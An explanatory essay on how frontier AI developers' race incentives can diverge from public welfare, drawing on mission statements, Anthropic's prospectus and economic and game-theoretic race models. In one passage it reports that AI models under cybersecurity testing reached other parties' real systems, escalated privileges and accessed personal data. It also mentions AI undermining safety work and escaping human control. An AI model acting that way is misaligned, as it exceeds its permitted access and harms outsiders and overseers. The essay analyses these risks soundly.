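# Why a developer's incentive to win the AI race can conflict with public welfare

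## What is the AI race, and what have the developers promised?

The AI race is the competition among a small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, to build the most capable artificial intelligence systems and earn money from them. Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. These models are general-purpose programs that write text and software, do research and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on their own. The leading developers say that they exist for the good of humanity. A company can compete hard and serve the public at once as long as the fastest and most profitable course is also best for everyone else. The two goals conflict when, for example, another month of safety testing would protect the public but lose customers to a rival.

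### The developers and the gaps between them

As of December 2026, three American companies lead the AI race: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; and Google, whose research arm, Google DeepMind, makes Gemini. Behind them are Meta, which owns Facebook, and xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes Grok. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and it became SpaceXAI in July (Gizmodo, 2026). Musk has since said he will rename it again (Reuters, *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI*, 2026). The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. China's strength lies partly in its number of developers. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American champions with dozens of capable Chinese companies.

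In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that the American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026, quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). He was arguing that a six-week delay to Anthropic's next model was a large sacrifice, so he had some reason to make the gaps look small. Outside measurements roughly agree with his estimate, though they are quite noisy.

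The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines many tests into a single index. *美国大模型为何再度领先* (祁, 2026) discusses the firm's early December ranking, in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon both scored 62, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and came twelfth. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held practically the whole top ten. But the firm had revised its index in late October, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more unpublished questions, and the same Kimi model had ranked fourth in the world under the old version. 祁 thinks the new test is fairer, because long, difficult tasks now matter more than stored knowledge. That seems right, but part of the sudden American lead still comes from the change in the index.

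The companies' ranking also changes quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Meta third among developers, SpaceXAI fourth and Google seventh, behind two Chinese companies. Three months later, Google was tied for second.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has the longest series of estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models. From 2023 to December 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Stanford University's AI Index reported in April 2026 that the gap had "effectively closed", and put the American lead in March at 2.7% (cited in Business Today, 2026). In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported a lag of up to nine months. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because a lead of a few percentage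 points on a test can correspond to many months of work, and the two countries' developers release their models at different times. A lag of six months to a year is a reasonable estimate for December 2026, though the exact figure is uncertain.

When a developer decides whether to wait, its lead over domestic competitors matters most. If the closest competitor is two or three months behind, a delay of one quarter can erase that lead.

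### What "winning" can mean

People who talk about winning this race have at least four different things in mind, and a company can win one while losing another.

Most plainly, developers are competing for market share, which means customers and the revenue that pays for the next model. Having the best model helps but doesn't guarantee the largest share. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored within one point of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest entry, and Kimi K3 within three points, each at roughly a third of the cost per task. Many buyers will accept a slightly lower score at that price. Meta has another way to reach a large market, as it plans to offer free versions that billions of people could use.

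Developers also compete to have the most capable model, which brings prestige, recruits and sales. But recent leads have been short, as Google's rise shows.

A third meaning is being first to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. If a better model shortens the time needed to build the next one, a company a few weeks ahead could see its lead grow, whereas before it would have shrunk. But the lead might not grow, since a rival a few weeks behind would soon have the same help. Still, a developer that believes its lead would compound has a strong reason to hurry, even though Amodei considers this stage the most dangerous. He wrote that, if unchecked,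 the process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems.

Some executives also argue that it matters which country leads. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* that American communities will be safer and richer if the United States and its allies lead. Whatever their merits, these are arguments for a national lead, not for any one company's. If Anthropic waited two months and OpenAI passed it, the American lead over China would be about the same, so an executive who cites China as a reason for speed still has to explain why his own company must lead.

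### What the developers have promised

All five of the American developers say their purpose is to benefit people at large. OpenAI's 2018 Charter says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* gives the company's purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Google DeepMind's *Finding humour in AI* gives the company's mission as "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". Meta describes itself as the company mainly focused on "personal superintelligence for everyone", meaning a highly capable AI assistant that each person directs. xAI's *Our Mission* says only "Understand the Universe", but a later job advert, SpaceXSI's *Member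 of Technical Staff*, adds that the company is building "Super Intelligence" to help humanity do so.

Promises this broad are hard to break, because almost any product benefits somebody and no date or number would show that a company had failed. OpenAI's Charter goes further than the rest by making a promise about the race itself. Worried about the late stages of AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", OpenAI committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI before it did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise leaves a lot to OpenAI's judgment, including whether a rival counts as safety-conscious, and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. Amodei has made a similar but looser statement for Anthropic, saying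 that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

In several of these statements of public purpose, the developer also argues for being ahead. OpenAI's Charter says the company "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence over AGI's effects. Zuckerberg argues that if other labs lead, power will shift from individuals towards large institutions. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which one developer's good practice pushes its rivals to match it, and says this works better for the company in the lead. He concedes in the same passage that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Any of these arguments may be sincere, and may be correct, but they make the developers' motives very hard to judge from the outside, because a company racing for profit and a company racing for its mission will act the same way until the mission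 requires giving up profit.

The circumstances of a statement can be a reason for caution, even though they don't make the argument wrong. Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *Zuckerberg's vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT* that Zuckerberg had made nearly the same case in a newspaper article two days before Meta reported that its free cash flow had fallen by 91%.

### How OpenAI's mission changed

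OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and American nonprofits must describe their mission to the tax authorities every year. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, compared OpenAI's nine filings and found six different wordings.

| Tax year | The stated aim | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Advance digital intelligence to benefit "humanity as a whole", "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; help the world build "safe AI technology" | The first wording, with a wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities" |
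| 2018–2019 | The same | The passage on open sharing disappears |
| 2020 | The same, for "humanity" | "As a whole" disappears |
| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity | OpenAI will itself develop and deploy safe AI, where it had earlier spoken of helping the world to build it |
| 2022–2023 | Build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity" | "Safely" appears |
| 2024 | Ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" | "Safely", "safe AI technology" and the clause on financial return all disappear |

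The last change drew attention mostly because it removed the word "safely". That word goes back only to 2022, not to every earlier filing as Gioino writes, though all of them made some reference to safe AI. The other deletion matters at least as much for the question of incentives. Until 2023, OpenAI told the tax authorities that a need for financial return did not constrain it. The filing for 2024, which came out in November 2025 as the company restructured to give investors ordinary shares, omitted that assurance.

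OpenAI responds that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal" of benefiting humanity. This has some merit, because the new sentence is nearly the same as one in the Charter, which OpenAI had used publicly for years, and the Charter still has a section on long-term safety. Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the change, reads it as a sign that profit now comes before safety. He argues more convincingly that outsiders will find it harder to hold the board to account for safety if the official mission doesn't mention it.

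Anthropic's wording has also changed, though less. Willison (2026) found that its 2021 documents promised to develop AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and that every later version up to 2024 refers to humanity's long-term benefit. Both versions include "responsibly" but not "safe". None of the five companies' short mission statements now contains the word "safe", so its absence is weak evidence of how a company behaves. Its removal is slightly stronger evidence, since somebody chose to take it out, but a company's conduct is much better evidence than either.

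### Safety frameworks and public benefit corporations

Two devices are supposed to turn such general aims into something firmer.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. In each, broadly, the developer names abilities that could do great harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or carrying out cyberattacks, and sets a threshold for each ability. If tests show that a new model crosses a threshold, the developer is meant to add stronger safeguards, such as tighter security against theft or filters on what users can ask, and in some cases to hold the model back. The developer writes the thresholds itself and can revise them, and under some frameworks its duties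 depend partly on what rivals do.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic is one, and so is OpenAI's operating company since the restructuring, while Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division belong to ordinary listed companies. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, and its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that Delaware law lets the directors of such a corporation weigh the stockholders' returns, the public purpose in the company's certificate, and the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects. Anthropic calls this "legal latitude". The law protects directors who give up profit for the public purpose, but it doesn't specify how much to give up or when.

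### Three claims that need separate evidence

The charge that incentives push developers to race regardless of what they have promised combines three claims, and people often treat evidence for one as proof of the others.

One claim is that a developer's private interest diverges from the public's. This could be true even of a company with no rivals, if it kept the profits from a risky product while other people bore part of the harm. Testing the claim requires asking who benefits and who is harmed when a developer moves faster.

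Another claim, which isn't obvious, is that competition widens the gap between a developer's incentives and public welfare. Amodei accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, in which rivals each lower their safety standards because the others do, but he also thinks that recruits and customers reward careful companies, which can pull standards up. Examples of careless developers can't settle the question, because the evidence has to show how a developer's care changes when a rival gets closer.

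The last claim is that promises and company structures fail to close the gap between developers' interests and the public's. Even if those interests diverge and competition widens the gap, a determined board or a strict framework might still restrain a developer. Only the developers' record can settle this, especially the occasions when keeping a promise would have meant losing money or falling behind in the race.

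## Why might the choice that pays a developer cost the public?

A developer deciding when to release a model compares what it will earn with what it may have to pay. The public's gains and losses are different, because the company doesn't bear all of the harm or keep all of the benefit, and because some of what it earns would otherwise have gone to a rival. These differences exist even if the people in charge aren't greedy or dishonest, and economists had studied them in other industries long before chatbots existed.

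### Four gaps between private and public value

The best-known conflict between a developer's interests and the public's is harm to outsiders. Such harm is the usual example of an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who made the decision. A factory that pours waste into a river saves money but harms everyone downstream. An AI model can harm anyone whose computer it can reach. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that four of Anthropic's models gained access to other parties' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One model found a password, used it to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and reached an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks, which may reassure its customers but doesn't help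 the person whose information the model reached.

Another gap between private and public benefit comes from revenue that a company takes from its rivals. Economists call this business stealing, although it is legal. If a customer moves $1m of spending from Gemini to Claude, Anthropic gains $1m in revenue and Google loses the same amount. The public gains only to the extent that the customer prefers Claude.

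Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) models companies racing for a patent. Suppose that a company's spending gives it a chance *h* of making the invention in any year, and that its rivals together have a chance *k*. The company's probability of being first is *h*/(*h* + *k*), while the invention arrives, whoever makes it, at a rate of *h* + *k*. The public cares only about when the invention arrives, but the company also cares about who makes it, and extra spending raises its probability of winning partly by lowering its rivals'. So each company spends more than is best for society, even if the patent is worth as much to its owner as the invention is to the public. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz (1980) likewise found that competition can make research go faster than is best for society, whereas a monopolist facing no threat of competition tends to go too slowly.

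A developer also can't pay more in damages than it has. If a court orders a company with $100bn to pay $1tn, the victims collect at most $100bn. The shareholders lose their shares but owe nothing more, so a worse accident would cost the company nothing extra. For smaller risks, insurance can restore some of the incentive to be careful, because insurers charge careless clients more. But Anthropic has warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed the capacity of any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

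The last gap has the opposite effect. Users often get far more from a product than they pay for it, and a company has no financial reason to hurry for the sake of benefits it can't charge for. William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators in the United States had kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created. If AI is similar, developers as a group may have too little reason to develop it.

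That is an average over whole technologies, but a developer choosing a release date faces a much narrower choice. If a rival already sells a model that is nearly as good, releasing a better one three months sooner gives users only three extra months of a small improvement. The release may still win the developer a large share of the market. It can therefore be worth a lot to the developer and little to users, even if AI as a whole is worth far more than people pay for it.

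### An invented example

Suppose a developer can release a model three months early. The early release would earn it $10bn, including $8bn that rivals would otherwise have earned, and give users $3bn of benefit beyond what they pay. It would also add a 1% chance of an accident that causes $1tn of harm, of which the company could pay $100bn.

| | Developer | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue taken from rivals | +$8bn | $0 |
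| New revenue | +$2bn | +$2bn |
| Benefit to users beyond the price | $0 | +$3bn |
| Expected cost of the accident | −$1bn | −$10bn |
| **Total** | **+$9bn** | **−$5bn** |

The developer gains $9bn and society loses $5bn. For simplicity, the example treats revenue as profit and assumes that the courts always make the company pay all it can.

A conflict isn't inevitable. If the accident would do $500bn of harm, its expected cost is $5bn, which equals the $5bn of new revenue and user benefit, so society breaks even. If the accident would do less harm, the release benefits both the developer and the public. But the developer's total is $9bn whether the accident would do $100bn, $500bn or $10tn of harm, because it pays $100bn in each case. The developer therefore has no financial reason to find out how much harm the accident would do, although that determines whether the release is good for the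 public.

Removing the ceiling on liability would only partly solve the problem. A developer that had to pay the full $1tn for an accident would face an expected cost of $10bn, equal to its earnings, so it would be indifferent about a release that costs society $5bn. That $5bn is the business taken from rivals minus the benefit to users. If all $10bn of earnings were new business, society would gain $3bn from the same release, with the same accident risk.

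### How much of the hurry comes from the contest for customers?

Nobody can observe this conflict directly, but *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a model of three labs to separate the effect of competition from the effect of danger that a lab does not bear itself. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. A lab that devotes more reaches AI that surpasses human experts sooner, which improves its odds of winning a large commercial prize. Getting there sooner also leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any one lab ruins all three.

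Gan then works out how much a month's delay must reduce the accumulated risk before it is worth taking. If the labs decided together, they would accept any month that cut the risk by more than *r*, the monthly cost of waiting, which Gan sets at 0.25%. A lab deciding for itself needs a cut of

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

*N* is the number of labs, and it multiplies *r* because each lab bears only one *N*th of the danger it adds. In the second term, which represents the contest, κ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds against a rival, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three labs, κ at 7.5% a month and π at one half, the two terms come to 0.75% and 7.5%, or about 8.3% in total. So a lab acting alone turns down delays that reduce the risk by more than thirty times as much as the group would require. The lab's requirement is 8 percentage points higher than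 the group's, with 7.5 points coming from the contest and half a point from the danger that the lab doesn't bear.

The 7.5 points are partly an assumption. Gan chose κ so that the labs would spend half of their computing power on capability research, so the figure is how strong the contest would have to be to explain that pace, rather than a measurement of its strength. The contest's share of the added risk also depends on which force one removes first. In the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% when the labs race and 6% when they act together. Removing the contest first lowers it to 12%, which closes about 91% of the gap. Removing the danger the labs don't bear first lowers it to 33%, which leaves 39% of the gap to the contest. The contest's average share is 65%, and it falls to 44% if the danger at full speed is 25%. Roughly half seems a fair estimate of its share, with a wide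 margin of error.

Gan counts only the labs' own commercial stakes, not the gains to users or the losses to everyone else, so going slower here would suit the three companies themselves.

### How much money is at stake

Anthropic's finances are the easiest to see because the company had to publish them before selling shares to the public. It filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports revenue of $16.3bn in the first half of 2026, 14 times the figure a year earlier. An amended filing a week later added the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts third-quarter revenue at $17.0bn, more than in the whole first half.

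Anthropic is close to breaking even on its operations. It made an operating profit of $974m in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567m in the third, when it spent $5.0bn on computing power at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. Most of the loss of about $80bn that it reported for the first half was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which used up no cash.

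The commitments are much larger. By the time of the amended filing, Anthropic had signed purchase agreements and leases worth about $895bn, nearly all for computing power and data centers. That is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Rijo says the payments will run over the next two decades. Spread evenly, they would come to about $45bn a year, less than the company now takes in, but they may not be spread evenly. Anthropic also can't easily get out of them, since 70% by value of the $630bn in contracts that Tully counted in the October filing were non-cancellable.

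Fixed commitments of this kind make waiting more expensive. If a company tests a model for another month, it loses revenue, and it saves almost nothing if it has already promised to pay for its computers, whereas a company that rents them by the day can rent fewer in the meantime. Anthropic also warned, Mills reports, that failing to meet some obligations could trigger defaults on others and put its access to computing power at risk.

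Still, Anthropic could survive a slow quarter. It held $122bn in cash and short-term investments before the listing, and the share sale raised another $81bn, according to *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026). Most of the pressure to hurry must therefore come from what the company hopes to gain or fears losing to rivals, rather than from the risk of running out of money.

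Investors have already paid for much of that hoped-for gain. At the offer price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth $1.5tn, or about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. On November 19, its first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50 and the company was briefly worth more than $2tn, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. That kind of price makes sense only if revenue keeps growing very quickly.

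The people who make the decisions hold large stakes. Anthropic's seven co-founders own about 240 million shares each, according to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the offer price, each holding was worth about $20bn, so a 1% move in the share price would change its value by about $200m. Staff also receive part of their pay in shares. Existing shareholders were selling only about 3% of the shares on offer, according to the terms set out two days before trading began in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

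The co-founders have promised to give most of their wealth away. This makes it less likely that they are motivated by personal luxury, but it doesn't remove the incentive, because a founder who wants to fund good causes has more to give if the shares go up. Such a founder may also feel better about wanting them to go up.

Anthropic shares these pressures with other developers. Google, Meta and OpenAI also pay for computing power long before they know how much they will earn from it.

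### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic describes this conflict to investors in its prospectus. According to Mills, the company says that its success depends in large part on developing the best frontier intelligence, and that capabilities may then "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching safety measures.

In the November amendment, Anthropic said that by its internal estimates it might "imminently" meet its Responsible Scaling Policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Nolan quotes a warning that Anthropic's models already write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work from the inside. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), reads recursive self-improvement as the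 core of the business plan, and takes the company to be claiming that it will lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic's own wording may be softer. But its *When AI builds itself* concedes that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control of AI systems. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic believes its commercial survival depends on a step that could endanger people who own none of its shares.

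Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, since shareholders may sue over one that was left out, and Anthropic listed more than 90 pages of them. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the filing's phrase "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Listing these risks doesn't show that Anthropic thinks them likely, but other evidence suggests that its leaders take them seriously. According to Nolan, Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Mowshowitz thinks that the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety, to make Anthropic look like a normal business.

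### What delay costs the public

A fair account should also include AI's possible benefits to the public. In the same prospectus, Anthropic says that AI could bring cures for major diseases within reach and greatly increase economic growth. If that is right, people lose some of those benefits whenever a useful model arrives late, and some die of illnesses that the model would have helped to cure.

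The economist Charles Jones of Stanford University set the two sides against each other in a simple model. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a planner who cares about everybody equally and must decide how long to keep using AI. Each year of use raises consumption by a proportion *g* and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. One more year therefore adds *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*) to well-being, where *c* is consumption, *u*(*c*) is the value of a year of life at that level, and *u*′(*c*) is the value of a little more consumption. It puts δ × *u*(*c*) at risk. The year is worth having if

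*g*/δ > *u*(*c*)/(*c* × *u*′(*c*)).

The right-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones takes it to be about 6 in the United States today. If AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% annual risk of extinction, the left-hand side is 10, so the planner goes ahead. With a 2% risk it falls to 5, and the planner never starts.

As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the planner eventually stops. When that happens depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption, each 1% rise in consumption is equally valuable however rich people are. The right-hand side then takes 40 years to climb from 6 to 10, where the planner stops. By then consumption has risen 55-fold and humanity has run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If the value of extra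 consumption falls faster (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2, compared with 1 for logarithmic utility), the planner stops after four or five years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of about 4%.

Changing one assumption, which nobody can measure precisely, produces this wide range. Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% falls inside it. A planner of the first kind might accept such a gamble if the rewards were large enough, but a planner of the second kind would refuse it. Jones also finds that people should accept more risk if AI lengthens their lives, because extra years don't lose their value the way extra consumption does.

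Jones's figures also allow a rough estimate of when a short delay is worthwhile. Losing three months of 10% annual growth would leave everyone about 2.5% poorer from then on than they would otherwise have been. Dividing that by 6 gives about 0.4%, so a three-month delay is worth the lost growth if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. The threshold should be higher if AI would also save lives during those months. About 15 million people, or 0.2% of humanity, die every three months, although no model could save more than a fraction of them at once.

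The main disagreement is over whether a delay would make AI that much safer. In Gan's main scenario it clearly would, because the chance of catastrophe falls by about 2 percentage points if all three labs slow down by one month. But Gan starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe. Someone who puts the total risk at half a percent would agree only if they believed that a three-month delay could remove most of it. Somebody also has to use the delay to learn how to make AI safer, and in Jones's basic model the annual risk doesn't fall while people wait. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* extends that model to study how long to pause before using AI. Its results, corrected in August 2025 to fix an error in the code, include cases where some pause is best.

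Spending money on safety is an alternative to taking more time. In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its annual output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. He concludes that spending at least 1% of output a year on reducing AI risk would be justified, even if one gives no weight to future generations.

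Unlike a developer, Jones's planner counts everyone's gains and everyone's deaths. His results show that a society might sensibly choose to move fast and accept a serious risk, but they can't show that a company has chosen correctly on society's behalf. A developer's shareholders receive an unusually large part of the gains, while people who own no shares face the same risk of death.

### Private reasons for care, and where they run out

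Developers do have selfish reasons to be careful. Rijo reports that Anthropic has more than 11,900 customers that each bring in at least $100,000 a year and about 250 that each bring in more than $10m. Mills notes that customers can cut their usage fairly quickly, so a model that leaked clients' files or deleted their databases would cost the company a lot of money within weeks. The market probably works well for failures of this kind, and developers don't need a law to make them prevent them.

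Customers mostly pay for protection from harm that they would suffer themselves. A bank that uses Claude to write software has good reason to care whether the software is secure. It has much less reason to pay extra for a model that won't help a stranger make a biological weapon, because the bank would bear only a tiny part of the damage. Some customers will still prefer a company with a good reputation, but buyers differ on what makes a reputation good, so insisting on a restriction can also hurt a company's reputation. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to put off buying its products.

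A developer's own market value can give it a stronger reason for care than the invented example suggests. The company in that example had $100bn to lose, while Anthropic's shareholders had $1.5tn at the offer price. A 1% chance of an accident that destroyed the company would cost them $15bn on average. That is more than the $10bn that the early release would earn, so on these figures the richer company should wait. But the $1.5tn also depends on staying near the front of the race. If investors would mark the company down by 1% for arriving three months late, the delay would also cost $15bn, and that loss, unlike the accident, is close to certain.

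The $1.5tn would not be available to compensate the victims either. It consists mostly of future profits that investors expect, and these would disappear after a disaster large enough to cause $1tn of harm. The victims could claim only the company's cash and other assets, which they would have to share with the suppliers it owes hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power.

Another weakness of lawsuits is that, to win damages, a victim usually has to show that a particular company caused a particular harm. This is feasible when a chatbot gives one person dangerous advice, but much harder when a criminal has used several models from different developers. If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to bring a case. Courts also mostly act only after harm has happened. A developer that takes a 1% risk of disaster will avoid the disaster 99 times in 100 and owe no damages. If it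 also reaches the market three months before a more careful rival, its investors may well conclude that the rival was too cautious.

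## How does a rival change the safety a developer chooses?

A careful developer that loses to a careless one gives up its profits without preventing any accident the careless one causes. How much caution makes sense for one company therefore depends on what the others do. Game theory studies choices like this, whose results depend on other people's choices. The best-known model of the AI race dates from 2013 and is simple enough to work through by hand. Most later models add something it left out.

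### The 2013 race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

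The number μ sets how much talent and resources matter compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 1, the weakest possible team can match the strongest by skipping every precaution while the strongest takes them all. If μ is 10, skipping precautions helps a team very little.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if any team causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is the team's enmity, or how much it loses when a rival succeeds instead. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. A company that cares only about its own revenue, and would earn nothing after losing, has an enmity of 1. A well-intentioned developer also has a high enmity if it is convinced that its rivals would misuse a powerful AI, and several developers give roughly this reason for wanting to lead.

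In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the difference is *es*, and the team gains ε*es*/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and those wins are now more likely to end in disaster. This costs it ε/*n*.

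The team keeps cutting until the gain equals the cost, which happens when *es*/μ = 1/*n*, or

*s* = μ/(*en*).

If μ is at least *en*, the teams choose full safety, because *s* can't go above 1. The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team gains by changing only its own choice.

When enmity (*e*) and μ are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the race has a 50% chance of ending in disaster. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. If enmity is halved to 0.5, two teams choose full safety, but five teams choose only 0.4.

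The racers also lose from this. At *e* = 1, each of the two teams wins half the time and its AI works half the time, so each expects a payoff of 0.25. If both were fully safe, each would expect 0.5. For *n* teams, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives each team's expected payoff as the expected safety multiplied by [1/*n* + (1 − *e*)(*n* − 1)/*n*]. With five teams at *e* = 1, each expects 0.04, compared with 0.2 if all were fully safe. These payoffs don't include harm to people outside the race.

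The two teams won't both stay at full safety, because each can gain by lowering its safety slightly. A team that drops to 0.9 while its rival stays at 1 wins 59.5% of the time and raises its expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.54. Its best reply to a rival at 1 is about 0.82. The rival's best reply to that is about 0.70, the next is about 0.62, and the replies continue down towards 0.5 without either team deciding to be reckless.

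### Why knowing more can make the race worse

The model's oddest result concerns information. Armstrong and colleagues also solve it for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| What each team knows | *e* = 1, μ = 1 | *e* = 1, μ = 2 | *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
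| Its own capability | 67% | 33% | 56% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% | 42% |

The race is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Each team must then assume that it has an average chance of winning, and so of causing the disaster itself. A team that learns it is weak knows that it will seldom win and that its lack of precautions will seldom matter, so it cuts safety sharply. At *e* = 1, a team with a capability of 0.2 chooses a safety level of only 0.1.

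When every team has full information, the danger depends on the gap between the top two teams. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety level *s*. To overtake it, the second team would have to choose a safety level below *s* − Δ, which would give it an expected payoff slightly below *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or full safety if its lead is bigger than *e*. At *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead takes an 80% risk of disaster, while one that is 0.6 ahead takes a 40% risk.

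When teams know their rivals' capabilities as well as their own, the danger usually rises further, as the middle column shows, but it can fall when enmity is low. At *e* = 0.5 and μ = 1, a leader that can see a gap of 0.5 or more chooses full safety, and such a gap occurs in a quarter of races. If teams know only their own capabilities, the leader can't tell how far ahead it is, and even the strongest possible team runs a 33% risk. Publishing everyone's capabilities therefore lowers the danger from 56% to 42%, although it would be zero if no team knew any capabilities, including its own.

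This result doesn't show that AI developers should keep more secrets. They already test each other's released models and can read public rankings, so complete ignorance isn't possible. The result also depends on a strict rule that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes that rule by adding luck. In its model, a lead improves a competitor's odds without guaranteeing a win, and a number *m*, called decisiveness, sets how much the lead helps. With capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6. When *m* is about 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. At lower values of *m*, luck matters more and public knowledge is safer. When luck decides everything, both sides choose full safety.

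Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s, in which the United States believed it was far behind and built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Most theories of arms races fit some historical cases, so this example shows only that the mechanism is possible.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

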